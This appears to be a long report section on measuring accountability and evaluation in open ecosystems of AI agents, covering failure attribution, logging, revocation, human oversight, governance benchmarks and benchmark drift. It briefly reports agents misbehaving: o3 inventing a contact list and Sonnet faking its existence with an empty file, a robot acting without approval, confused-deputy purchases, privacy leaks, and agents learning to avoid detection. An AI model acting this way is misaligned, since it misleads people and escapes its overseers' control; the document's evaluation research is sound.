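Scores for finding the step where a run went wrong have risen a lot since 2025. *DeFA* (2026), which traces which earlier steps each step relied on and which later steps it influenced, found the exact step in 52.7% of failures on one benchmark and in 80.3% of the text-based runs in Who&When Pro. Better language models and easier data probably account for much of this rise. When every method used the same model, *DeFA* beat the best rival by 8 to 10 points on the first benchmark and 4 to 8 points on the second. On the second, simple step-by-step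 reading already found 66–72% of the steps. *DeFA* identified the kind of error in only 34–41% of the Who&When Pro runs, so it can often find the right step without identifying what went wrong there.

Failures are still hard to attribute in long logs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that methods built around an expected pattern of interaction became worse at identifying the responsible agent in some longer runs, perhaps because they miss failures that don't fit the pattern. *StepFinder* (2026) is faster and cheaper than methods that ask a language model for a verdict, and it gives extra weight to early steps. This weighting presumably helps on benchmarks that blame the earliest decisive error, but in a dispute between companies it would favour the one whose agent acted last.

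Tools that identify which agent caused a failure were made for debugging, where a wrong answer wastes an engineer's time. If the answer decides who pays compensation, a mistake harms someone innocent. The usual accuracy measure, which *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines as the share of failed runs in which the tool names the right agent, counts naming the wrong agent the same as naming none. Suppose one tool names an agent in all 100 cases and is right in 60, while another names an agent in only 40 cases and is right in 38. The first has the higher accuracy, but it names the wrong agent 40 times and the second only twice. For disputes, an evaluator should report how often the tool is wrong when it names an agent, and the share of cases in which it names none.

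The experiments also gave each tool the full log of a team that was trying to cooperate. In the camera purchase, the buyer and the shop each have half of the log, and the shop may have a reason to alter its half.

### Outcomes without a single culprit

Even with a complete log, a failure may not be attributable to one agent. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village in which OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

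The earliest-error rule assigns the blame to o3, which helps anyone trying to fix o3. But the search lasted four days because Sonnet made the file and the other agents believed it over the people correcting them. If each agent had belonged to a different company, o3's operator could reasonably have refused to pay for all the wasted time.

In other cases, no single action is decisive. Take the traffic game, and suppose that a day counts as a failure if the average trip takes more than 70 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the average is 91 minutes. Moving one agent to the emptier road lowers it to 88, so no single correction turns the failure into a success. At least ten agents would have to move, and any ten of the 47 would do. (The definition used by Zhang and colleagues also assumes that agents take turns, whereas these agents chose their roads at the same time.)

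Reid and colleagues call this *diffuse causation*. The harm comes from a combination of actions that were each reasonable, so even with better logs, an investigator can attribute it only to the whole group. An evaluator could report the smallest number of participants who would have had to act differently to prevent the outcome. This number is one for the wrong price and ten for the traffic jam. When it is large, penalising any one agent is unlikely to help.

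Another option is to assign responsibility beforehand. Reid and colleagues suggest attaching it to roles, such as the owner of a system or the person who approves certain actions. For example, the road operator could agree to answer for long delays, whichever agents cause them. The metric is the share of foreseeable failure types for which a named party has accepted responsibility. This works where there is an operator or a common agreement, but in an open environment there may be nobody to accept the role.

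### Five handovers

Delegation adds further places where a record can go missing. Suppose a buyer's request passes through five handovers, from her shopping agent to a search agent, then to a price-comparison service, and so on. If each handover is properly recorded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all five records exist is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

An operator could truthfully report that 95% of handovers are recorded, while investigators could reconstruct only 77% of chains with five handovers and 60% of chains with ten. To reconstruct 95% of the five-handover chains, operators would need to record about 99% of handovers.

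If gaps in the five records occur independently, about 77% of chains are intact, which is close to the worst case. The worst case is 75%, when no two gaps fall in the same chain and they break 5 × 5% = 25% of chains. If the gaps always fall together, for example because all five records depend on one server that is sometimes down, 95% of chains are intact. An evaluator can avoid assuming independence by sampling whole chains and counting those with no gaps.

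Investigators with a complete chain still have to identify the right principal. Suppose they have the full chain in 77% of cases, a tool then identifies the right agent 53.5% of the time, and 90% of agents have a verified principal. If these chances are independent, investigators reach the right principal in 0.77 × 0.535 × 0.9 ≈ 37% of cases. This combined figure is more useful to an injured buyer than any of the three rates alone, because she needs all three steps to succeed.

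A complete record can still be false. When several organisations take part, Reid and colleagues recommend that each signs the log of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the organisation to its account, but doesn't prove that the action took place. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for blockchain records, which can show that a message existed at a certain time and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it was true. An evaluator could measure accuracy by making test purchases and checking the logs against the known details.

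### Acting within authority

The *share of actions within delegated authority* is more informative if it counts only actions with consequences, such as payments, data transfers and contracts. Otherwise, a large number of harmless actions can hide violations. Suppose an agent makes 950 searches and 50 payments, and ten of the payments exceed its mandate. Then 99% of its actions are within its authority, but only 80% of its payments are.

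The evaluator also has to decide whose authority to check. Suppose the search agent, which may not spend money, asks a payment agent to buy a camera, and the payment agent does. The payment agent had permission to pay, so its log shows no violation, but the buyer never approved the purchase. Reid and colleagues call this a *confused deputy* failure, and note that language models are prone to it because they tend to trust requests from upstream. An evaluator therefore has to compare each payment with what the original principal, here the buyer, approved. Each handover should also narrow the permissions it passes on, so a second metric is the share of handovers where the receiving agent gets no more authority than its part of the job requires.

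Authority can also end while a task is running, as when the procurement agent's principal lowered the agent's spending limit during a negotiation. The *time to revocation* is the time from when a principal withdraws a permission until no service accepts it. An evaluator can measure this by revoking a test credential, trying it at regular intervals on every service that accepted it, and recording when each one rejects it.

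The evaluator should report the longest time any service takes to stop accepting the credential, not the average. If 99 services stop within one minute and one takes 24 hours, the average is about 15 minutes, but a thief could use the slow service for the whole day. The evaluator should also report the longest time that any agent launched by a terminated agent keeps running after the termination, since such agents can carry on without anyone in charge.

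Reid and colleagues see no reliable way, in an open environment, to tell everyone who might check a credential that it has been revoked. Existing systems instead let credentials expire quickly. If a credential lasts one hour, a thief can use it for at most an hour after its owner stops renewing it. But an agent that runs for 30 days then needs 720 renewals. If one renewal in 1,000 fails, the agent has a 51% chance of at least one interruption. So anyone reporting revocation times should also report how often legitimate agents lose access by mistake.

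### Can a person step in?

*Time to human intervention* is the time from the first sign of trouble in the logs until a person's decision takes effect. It is more useful when split into the time until someone notices, the time they need to decide, and the time until the decision takes effect, because delays at each stage have different remedies. More reviewers may shorten the first two stages but won't help if no one has the authority or the technical means to stop the agent.

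A quick decision can also be a careless one. If agents send 600 approval requests per hour and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to consider each one properly, she can handle 120 per hour, and the queue grows by 480 per hour unless someone adds reviewers or slows the agents down. She may also begin to approve requests without reading them, which would shorten the measured response times. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking the length of the queue, the time spent on each request and how often reviewers overrule an agent. A low overrule rate is ambiguous, because it can mean that the agent makes few mistakes or that reviewers have stopped paying attention.

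Evaluators can plant errors to find out whether reviewers miss them because of their workload or because they are hard to spot. The evaluator inserts requests that should be refused and counts how many the reviewers catch. Suppose they catch 90 out of 100 when they have plenty of time, but only 60 under their normal workload. The workload then accounts for 30 of the 40 missed errors, and the other 10 are hard to spot even with plenty of time. The test covers only the kinds of error the evaluator thought to plant, and reviewers may be more alert if they know about it.

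Reviewers also have to understand what they see. Reid and colleagues suggest giving them finished jobs and asking them to explain what happened, on what evidence, and where someone could have stepped in. The evaluator then scores how accurate the explanation is, how long it took and which handovers it missed. This matters more as the number of agents grows, because the reasons for a decision may be scattered over many logs. A model's written reasoning is useful evidence, though it does not always match what the model acts on. Reid and colleagues also warn against using oversight scores to train agents, since this could teach them to avoid detection.

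### Putting the harm right

For the buyer whose camera never came, the most important measure may be the *time to redress*, from the loss until she gets a refund or a working camera. This is easy to misreport when some complaints are never resolved. If four of ten buyers get their money back after three days and the other six never do, the average time to redress is three days. The *share redressed within 30 days*, here 40%, is a better measure because it counts all ten buyers.

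Redress needs several kinds of proof. Zhu and colleagues distinguish proof that an agent carried out a task, that the result met the agreed conditions, that the payment matched those conditions, and that a particular party is liable for a failure. The buyer's payment record shows that €300 reached the shop, but not whether the parcel arrived. Software can check some of these facts, for example by holding the money until a delivery service confirms the parcel's arrival. A person still has to decide whether a scratched lens counts as "good condition".

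In a marketplace with common rules, the operator can provide a disputes process or a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final. A cooling-off period may prevent losses that would otherwise need redress, so a fall in complaints can be a better sign than faster refunds. But complaints can also fall because buyers have given up complaining. An evaluator could check by asking a random sample of buyers, including those who never complained, whether they lost money.

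### A governance score for robots

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these measures in a test, but for robots in simulated homes instead of an open ecosystem. In one example, a robot has to fetch a mug that it cannot see, and may open a cabinet only with a supervisor's approval. One robot opens the cabinet without approval and another asks first, but both deliver the mug, so both have a task success of 100%.

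The benchmark scores each robot on how well it keeps to permitted actions (capability), recovers from faults (recovery), copes with changed software and permissions (evolution), and responds to people and keeps records (accountability). Each part averages several metrics. For capability, the robot that opened the cabinet had one unauthorised action out of four, which is worth 0.75, and got 0 for bypassing a block. With full marks on the third metric, its score is (0.75 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.58. The overall score is the average of the four parts:

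$$\text{GovScore} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(G_{\text{capability}} + G_{\text{recovery}} + G_{\text{evolution}} + G_{\text{accountability}}\right)$$

Four systems each went through 125 scenarios, in which the researchers tightened permissions, injected faults, changed software versions or had a supervisor intervene.

| System | Task success | Capability | Recovery | Evolution | Accountability | Overall |
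|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims only to finish the task | 89.6% | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.577 |
| Writes its own control code | 88.0% | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.636 |
| Picks the most feasible action | 89.6% | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.723 |
| Has a governance filter | 69.6% | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.944 |

The first three systems have almost the same task success but differ widely in governance. The third does fairly well on capability with no information about the rules. It avoids actions it predicts are unlikely to succeed, and forbidden actions were often ones it had not trained on. Its compliance is therefore accidental and might end if someone trained it on those actions.

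With the filter, task success was 20 percentage points lower, a difference of 25 failures. Twelve of these came from the 25 scenarios in which a supervisor intervened. The filtered system detected and obeyed every intervention and finished 52% of those tasks, while the first and third systems detected none and finished every task. Some of the interventions were orders to stop, and a robot that obeys such an order should not finish. The measure of task success counts this obedience as failure, so it probably overstates how much governance reduces performance.

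The recovery score barely distinguishes the systems, and Qin and colleagues accept that their fault scenarios were too easy for this purpose. Every system gets nearly full marks, so the recovery score adds about 0.25 to each overall score. Without it, the gap between the best and worst systems would grow from 0.37 to 0.49.

The filtered system could also be expected to win because the researchers built it with a log and checks for permissions, changed conditions and software versions, which are largely what the benchmark tests. The result shows that the benchmark can detect such checks, but not that a high score leads to fewer accidents or easier investigations in real use. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that two of the other systems were simplified imitations of published designs.

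For an open ecosystem, the main gap is that the researchers did not run the part of the benchmark in which several robots delegate to one another under different authorities. In most scenarios, they could also derive the right answer from a permissions table they wrote themselves. The buyer and the camera shop share no such table, so an evaluator could apply this method to the buyer's agent but not to the whole transaction.

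### What researchers have only proposed

Zhu and colleagues propose a longer list of metrics for open networks of agents, noting that existing experiments often measure only speed, cost or resistance to a single attack. They do not report values for the new metrics, some of which have partial counterparts in other research.

| Proposed metric | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in attributing responsibility | Blame within closed teams, from full logs (Zhang and colleagues; *DeFA*) |
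| Completeness of execution records | Simulated robots (Qin and colleagues) |
| Detection of departures from authority | Counts of violations by robots and office assistants, but not of how many a monitor would catch |
| Privacy leakage | Meeting summaries by language models (cited by Reid and colleagues) |
| Cost of human audits | About 27 minutes per failure, from the experts' hours in Zhang and colleagues |
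| Verifiability of identities | Partial counts, such as the known principals on Moltbook |
| Accuracy of capability checks | Apparently none in an open network |
| Time for a revocation to spread | Apparently none in an open network |
| Quality of updates to trust records | Apparently none in an open network |
| Ability to contest an outcome | Apparently none in an open network |
| Interoperability between protocols | Apparently none in an open network |

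Most of the metrics that have some data are ones a researcher can obtain from a single log or simulation. Several of the others require organisations to run a test together. Revocation is probably the easiest place to start, because revoking a test credential does no harm and the result is a time, which needs no interpretation. The ability to contest an outcome is harder to measure, since people must first agree on what a fair hearing would be.

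Some of these metrics also conflict. More detailed records make it easier to settle disputes, but they can expose what users wanted, whom they dealt with and what data they shared. Language models don't reliably keep such information secret. Reid and colleagues cite tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of meeting summaries, despite explicit instructions to protect it. A registry that published every handover might score perfectly on completeness, but few buyers would want to use it, so an evaluator should measure both completeness and leakage on the same system.

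## What happens to a score when the participants change?

Suppose an evaluator measures in March how quickly services stop accepting a revoked credential. In September she may get a different answer, because some services have left, others have joined, and the rest have changed their software. Attack success rates, customer welfare and most other measures of an ecosystem can change for the same reasons. She has to find out why a score changed, and she can't conclude from an unchanged score that the ecosystem stayed the same.

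One can write a score as a function of three things:

$$S_t = f(A_t, P_t, I_t)$$

*A* is the agent under test, *P* the population it meets and *I* the infrastructure it uses, each at time *t*. An ordinary benchmark keeps *P* and *I* the same, so a higher score means a better agent, apart from chance differences between runs. In an open ecosystem, all three can change between tests.

### Four sources of change

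Participants enter and leave open ecosystems, sometimes within days. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study of MCP servers on the public internet, reports that 41.6% of the servers it had confirmed disappeared between two scans about 72 hours apart, though some may only have been offline temporarily. At that rate, half the servers would be gone in about four days, but losses probably slow once the shortest-lived servers have gone. Even so, an agent that passes a test on Monday could fail it on Thursday because a tool it needs no longer exists.

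The kind of participant can change too. Reid and colleagues expect a growing share of customers to use their own agents to contact a company's service agent. A company can offer a separate entry point for agents, but it can't make them identify themselves and use it.

An operator can also update an agent without changing its name. The camera shop's agent may keep its registry entry and signed card while the shop replaces its model, instructions or tools. The buyer's evaluator may notice only that the agent bargains harder than it did last week. The buyer's own agent can change in the same way if she rents its model from a developer who updates it.

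Agents can adapt to one another even when nobody replaces a model. An agent with a memory can reuse what worked in one negotiation in the next, and its operator can rewrite its instructions after looking at the sales figures. If real businesses learned to exploit the first-offer bias found in Magentic Marketplace by making quick, poor offers, customers' agents would score lower without having changed.

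Finally, agents alter the infrastructure. In the AI Village, they built a public code repository where outside agents could contact them, added files for other agents to read, and revised their conventions when contacts went badly. Reid and colleagues point out that such conventions can outlast the agents that introduced them. A new agent's score would then depend partly on how well that agent follows conventions set by agents that have already left.

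### Tools that agents help to write

Reid and colleagues cite work from the UK AI Security Institute as evidence that agents are reshaping infrastructure. According to their summary, signs of AI authorship in public agent tools rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

The original 62% figure applies only to newly created servers. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 19,388 public MCP servers that offered 177,436 tools. Of the servers created in February 2026, 62% showed signs of AI assistance within their first month, compared with 6% of those created in January 2025. Across the whole collection, 28% of servers showed such signs, and these held 36% of the tools.

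Stein counted a server as AI-assisted if its public code history contained any one of four kinds of evidence: a label naming an AI coding agent as co-author, a settings file for such an agent, a contribution from a known AI account, or a mention of an AI tool in a developer's notes. This method misses developers who use AI without leaving a trace, so the true share is probably higher. But a settings file doesn't show how much of the code the AI wrote. Some of the increase could come from better labelling. Claude accounts for 69% of the AI-assisted servers, and if developers switched to it from assistants that leave no label, the measured share would rise even if they used AI no more than before.

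"Assistance" also covers cases where a person asked a coding agent to write a tool. The study therefore doesn't show that agents add tools to the registries on their own initiative, although Reid and colleagues say that agents, instead of human operators, increasingly stock public tool directories.

A security test from early 2025 would leave out most of the tools that agents can now find. According to Stein, the number of public tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, and the number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 to 1,578. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, made up 27% of downloads in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026, though downloads measure installations rather than use. Stein recorded each server only once, so the data don't include how many servers changed while keeping the same name.

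### One score, two changes

A shopping agent scored 70 out of 100 last year. Its developer has since released a new version, which scores 70 this year. The headline score suggests that the update achieved nothing. Suppose, however, that the evaluator can test both versions in both years' populations, with the same infrastructure throughout:

| | Last year's population | This year's population | Effect of the new population |
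|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 70 | 50 | −20 |
| New agent | 85 | 70 | −15 |
| Effect of the new agent | +15 | +20 | |

The new version is better in both populations, but this year's population is harder for both versions. The two effects cancel out.

How large each effect is depends on which change the evaluator makes first. If she replaces the agent first, the score rises from 70 to 85, and the new population then lowers it to 70. The agent gets credit for 15 points. If she replaces the population first, the score falls from 70 to 50, and the new agent then raises it to 70. Now the agent gets credit for 20 points:

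$$0 = \underbrace{(85-70)}_{\text{agent}} + \underbrace{(70-85)}_{\text{population}} = \underbrace{(50-70)}_{\text{population}} + \underbrace{(70-50)}_{\text{agent}}$$

The results differ by 5 points because the new agent copes better with the new population than the old agent does. Neither change alone accounts for those 5 points. The evaluator could average the two orders and credit the agent with 17.5 points, but this is only a convention, and it is usually better to choose the comparison that fits the decision. A principal deciding whether to install the update today needs the 20-point figure, because her agent will trade in today's population. The 15-point figure measures how much the update would have helped last year.

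With other numbers, the order could decide whether the update looks good or bad. If the new agent scored 45 in this year's population, it would be 5 points worse than the old agent in that population, but 15 points better in last year's. If the infrastructure changed too, there would be six possible orders for the three changes, and the evaluator would need scores for eight combinations of old and new agent, population and infrastructure.

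She will usually have only the two 70s. If she kept the old agent, she can run it in today's population and get the 50. To get the 85, she needs last year's population, which no longer exists unless someone stored a copy as a reference population.

### Why ratings drift

Some evaluators rank agents by their results against one another instead of giving them a score out of 100. A common method is the *Elo rating*, first used for chess players. To apply it to bargaining, an evaluator could say that the agent with the larger share of the surplus wins. If agents A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the expected share of wins for A is

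$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

An agent with a 200-point lead should therefore win about 76% of the time. After each negotiation, A's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*<sub>A</sub>), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* is a constant such as 16. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 100 points to every agent's rating would not change its predictions. A rating of 1,600 therefore has meaning only within the pool of agents that produced it. If every agent improves equally at bargaining, their ratings stay the same.

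Ratings can also rise when nobody improves. For example, ten agents might have an average rating of 1,500. Ten weaker agents join with a starting rating of 1,500, lose 100 points each to the original ten, and leave. The original agents now average 1,600, although they bargain exactly as before. Strong newcomers lower the existing agents' ratings by taking points from them.

When an agent is updated but keeps its name, its rating lags behind its actual strength. If a new model makes the agent 200 points stronger, it at first gains only about 4 points per negotiation against equally rated opponents. Its rating will match neither the old version's strength nor the new one's for dozens of negotiations.

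A change in the mix of opponents is harder to correct for. Suppose A beats B in 75% of negotiations, B beats C in 75%, and C beats A in 75%. If 80% of A's opponents are copies of B and 20% are copies of C, A wins 65% of its negotiations. If those proportions reverse, A wins 35%. Elo adjusts for opponents' overall strength, but not for an agent doing unusually well or badly against particular opponents. An evaluator who looked only at ratings could conclude that A had become worse, although only the mix of its opponents had changed.

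### When the score changes the market

Sellers may have become tougher because so many buyers used the old shopping agent, in which case the old agent helped cause its own 20-point loss. The comparison of the old and new agents doesn't account for this possibility, because it treats changes in the agent and changes in the population as independent.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for predictions. The paper calls a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome it is about. For example, if a bank expects a customer to default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, she becomes more likely to default.

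Let *θ* be the settings of a predictive model, and let 𝒟(*θ*) describe the cases that arise when people act on its predictions. The *performative risk* is the model's average error on the cases that it helps to produce:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

Here *Z* is a case and *ℓ* is the model's error on it. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower performative risk when each is judged on the cases it would produce. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the cases this one has already produced, so retraining on those cases returns the same model.

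Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same arithmetic applies to a registry that forecasts how often a good shop's sales go well. Suppose a better forecast brings the shop more business and lets it improve its service, so the true chance of a sale going well is 0.7 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5). If the registry's operator starts with a forecast of 0.70, 74% of sales go well. She raises the forecast to 0.74, and 74.8% go well. After a few more rounds she reaches 0.75, where the forecast matches the outcome and she has no reason to change it.

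This stable forecast has an average squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of 0.83 would be too optimistic, since only 77% of sales would go well, but its average squared error would be slightly lower, at 0.1833. The exaggerated forecast makes good outcomes more common and therefore easier to predict. So a stable forecast need not have the smallest error.

A small error also doesn't mean that people are better off. The bank's model could be stable and quite accurate even if a lower interest rate would have prevented many of the defaults. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly discusses whether predictors that shape outcomes are valuable, even when no efficient test can distinguish their forecasts from the true outcomes.

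The same thing can happen when buyers act on a ranking of agents. Suppose a new shopping agent saves its users 12% when hardly anyone has it. For every 10% of buyers who adopt it, the saving falls by one percentage point, because sellers learn its tactics. The ordinary agent always saves 5%. A website tests both agents each month, and buyers gradually switch to the better one. They stop switching when 70% have the new agent, because both agents then save 5%. The result is stable, but buyers save no more than before the new agent existed. If only 35% had adopted it, the average saving across all buyers would be 6.2%.

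If every buyer instead followed the latest ranking at once, the market would never settle. The new agent would save only 2% once all buyers used it, so they would all drop it. It would then save 12% again, and they would all return to it. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar case in which retraining alternates between two answers forever.

They also prove that retraining leads to a single stable point if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex, and if the cases don't change too much when the model changes slightly. In the registry example, each round removes four-fifths of the remaining distance to 0.75. Under related conditions, stable models are also close to optimal ones. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the stability guarantee to more situations, including some with several learners.

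The original theory assumes that a model produces the same cases whenever someone deploys it. This does not hold in open ecosystems. If an operator brings back last year's shopping agent, some sellers will have already learned its tactics and others will never have seen it.

### How a benchmark goes stale

Reid and colleagues apply the idea of performativity to agent benchmarks. A benchmark reflects the ecosystem at the time it was built. Organisations then deploy the agents that passed, and those agents become part of the ecosystem that later agents face. The benchmark therefore becomes less valid, even though nobody has changed it.

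In their hypothetical example, an agent that books reservations passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, dozens of agents from many providers may be competing for scarce slots, the marketplace may require faster replies, and the other agents may have adapted their strategies.

Suppose a group of restaurants has 60 free tables, and each booking agent has to reserve ten. Five agents make only 50 requests, so every request can succeed. Forty agents make 400 requests, and at most 15% can succeed, however good the agents are. The old result could be misleading because all 40 agents might still score 100% on the old benchmark. One principal could get more tables by paying for a faster agent, but other people would lose those tables.

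This argument comes without a measurement of how fast benchmarks lose their value. The speed probably depends on what they test. Whether an agent keeps to its spending limit depends mainly on the agent, so an old test of this may remain useful for some time, at least until sellers find new ways to trick the agent. The result of a bargaining test depends directly on how sellers bargain, which they can change quickly.

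### When developers respond to the benchmark

Benchmarks also affect what developers build. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which six developers of AI models compete over 40 monthly rounds. The market also contains an evaluator, a regulator, news media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Language models make the decisions of the developers, funders and regulator in one version of the simulation, and fixed rules make them in the other.

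Each developer's model has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and working as an agent. A benchmark score is a weighted sum of these abilities plus random error. Developers can't see the exact weights, so they estimate them from their scores and decide what to improve. Customers choose a model partly by its published scores, but their satisfaction depends on its true abilities and on which of those abilities they need. Dave and colleagues measure the gap between each benchmark's score and customer satisfaction, giving more weight to customers whose needs resemble what the benchmark tests.

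*Private holdouts* are benchmarks whose questions the evaluator keeps secret so that developers can't prepare for them. When the evaluator in the language-model version of the simulation replaced public benchmarks with private ones, the gap shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks. In all ten runs, it widened on the other three, which test clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and instruction following.

The gap widened because the private questions give weight to a slightly different mix of abilities. In a simplified example with two abilities, a public medical benchmark gives 65% of its weight to knowledge and 35% to reasoning, while the private version gives 50% to each. Other benchmarks give most of their weight to reasoning, so a developer has built a model that scores 0.5 on knowledge and 0.8 on reasoning. It scores about 0.61 on the public version and 0.65 on the private one. The doctors who use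 it are no more satisfied, so if the public score was already too high, the private score is even further off.

A model with 0.5 for both abilities would score 0.5 on either version, so the change of weights matters here only because the developer had already adapted to the other benchmarks. The simulation supports this explanation. When Dave and colleagues applied the private weights to developers' abilities at the end of a run, they got the direction of the change right on all 13 benchmarks, but when they used the abilities from the start, they got it wrong on three. Secrecy itself had little effect on what developers built. In the rule-based version, 93–96% of the change in the gap came from scoring the same abilities with different weights.

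Several of these results depend on numbers the researchers chose by hand, including the benchmark weights and the customers' needs. If they counted only customers who care strongly about safety, the gaps on four of the 13 benchmarks would switch between shrinking and widening. When the simulation started with a different set of benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the rule-based version. Dave and colleagues therefore present the simulation as a source of hypotheses to test on real leaderboards, not as a forecast.

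The simulation also leaves out much of what changes scores in an open ecosystem. No developer enters or leaves the market. A model's score depends only on its own abilities, so a stronger rival can take its customers but can't lower its score. The simulated leaderboard shows each model's best result so far, so published scores never fall, and a drop like the old shopping agent's from 70 to 50 could not happen.

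## Which test designs can cope with changing participants?

An evaluator can choose what to hold fixed in a test and what to vary, even though she can't stop participants from changing. She can store a population of agents, hide some partners from developers, pair every agent with every other, simulate how the mix of agents shifts, recalibrate her scores at intervals, or look for the worst partners an agent could meet. These six designs suit different questions and fail in different ways.

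### A stored reference population

To find out what the new shopping agent would have scored last year, the evaluator needs last year's population. A *reference population* is a fixed set of agents whose models, instructions, tools and memory she saves and restores to the same state before every test. Two agents tested a year apart then meet identical partners, so any difference in their scores beyond chance comes from the agents themselves.

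An evaluator often can't store a complete copy of an agent. The camera shop's agent probably runs on a model that the shop rents from a developer. The evaluator might obtain the agent's instructions, but the developer can change or withdraw the model at any time. The evaluator can avoid this by using models whose weights anyone can download, though these may bargain differently from the commercial agents that most shops use.

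Like any fixed benchmark, a stored population of agents becomes outdated, although new scores remain comparable with old ones. Developers who can practise against the stored agents can also tune their own agents to them.

### Why one rank is not enough

The evaluator also has to choose how many agents of each kind to store, and that choice can decide which agent wins. Suppose agent A scores 9 with cooperative partners and 2 with exploitative ones, while agent B scores 6 and 5. If a share *c* of partners is cooperative, their average scores are

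$$S_A = 9c + 2(1-c) = 2 + 7c \qquad S_B = 6c + 5(1-c) = 5 + c$$

| Cooperative partners | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 25% | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| 50% | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| 75% | 7.25 | 5.75 |
| 100% | 9.00 | 6.00 |

A leads only when more than half the population is cooperative, so an evaluator who stored 60% cooperative partners would correctly rank A first, and one who stored 40% would correctly rank B first.

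A report should therefore plot scores against the population mix instead of giving a single ranking, and mark the range where the real mix probably lies. If an estimated 60–80% of partners are cooperative, A is the better choice. If the estimate is 40–60%, either could be better, and learning more about the population would help more than testing A and B again.

The curve is a straight line only because the agents meet partners one at a time and each partner behaves the same way in any mix. In a market where sellers react to one another's prices, the evaluator would have to run the test at several mixes instead of calculating the curve from its two ends.

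### Partners that developers have never met

In this design, the evaluator lets developers practise in the test environment but keeps some of the other participants secret until the final test, so developers can't tune their agents to those participants. Every agent then meets the same hidden participants for the first time, in the same environment.

Melting Pot, a set of tests for agents that learn by trial and error, established this procedure before language-model agents were common. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) give the example of a company that doesn't know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, and whose share may change from day to day. The researchers built 21 games and combined them with stored groups of partners into about 85 scenarios. The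 tested agents are a minority among strangers in *visitor* mode and the majority in *resident* mode. A third mode fills every place with copies of one agent to find out what happens if everyone behaves like it.

The score is the average reward of the tested agents, rescaled so that the worst agent in a scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1. For comparison, the researchers included an agent that acted at random and one trained directly on the test scenario. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps the procedure and assumes the tested agents already know the game, so low scores suggest trouble interacting with unfamiliar agents.

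Good results in training often did not carry over to games with strangers. In two coordination games, some agents trained to maximise the group's reward did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but fell closer to random play among strangers. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. But in a game where someone has to clean a river so that berries can grow, only the agents trained for the group's reward did significantly better than chance.

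The Concordia contest applied the same idea to language models in late 2024. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five settings: haggling over fruit, agreeing on a pub with friends, organising a strike, forming an alliance between two villages, and playing small games on a reality show. Agents wrote their intended actions, and a "game master" program decided what happened. All entries used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so teams could compete only on the software around it.

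After two months of practice on public scenarios, 25 teams submitted final entries, which the organisers ran in 14 hidden scenarios. The average score was 0.43, where 0 and 1 are the theoretical minimum and maximum. Only five entries did significantly better than the contest's baseline agent. Persuasion, negotiation and coordination each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required them. Several participants had scored much higher on the public scenarios, which suggests they had tuned their agents to them.

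The organisers then had the five best entries and the baseline play with one another, and the order changed:

| Entry | Elo in the hidden scenarios | Elo in the final |
|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| Super agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| Cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| Loss aversion agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| Baseline | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

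Megamind, the earlier leader, came last when its partners were other strong entries, behind even the baseline. Its earlier lead over Cgcal was only 24 points, which means an expected win rate of 53%. Cgcal's lead of 128 points in the final means 68%. Smith and colleagues also ranked the finalists by three voting methods. All three kept the same top three but put Megamind fourth, so its fall is more certain than its exact position.

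Each published result reveals something about the hidden partners, so they do not stay hidden indefinitely. Teams in this contest made 878 submission attempts, mostly to the practice phase. Partners written by one group of organisers may also resemble one another more than unfamiliar agents in an open ecosystem would.

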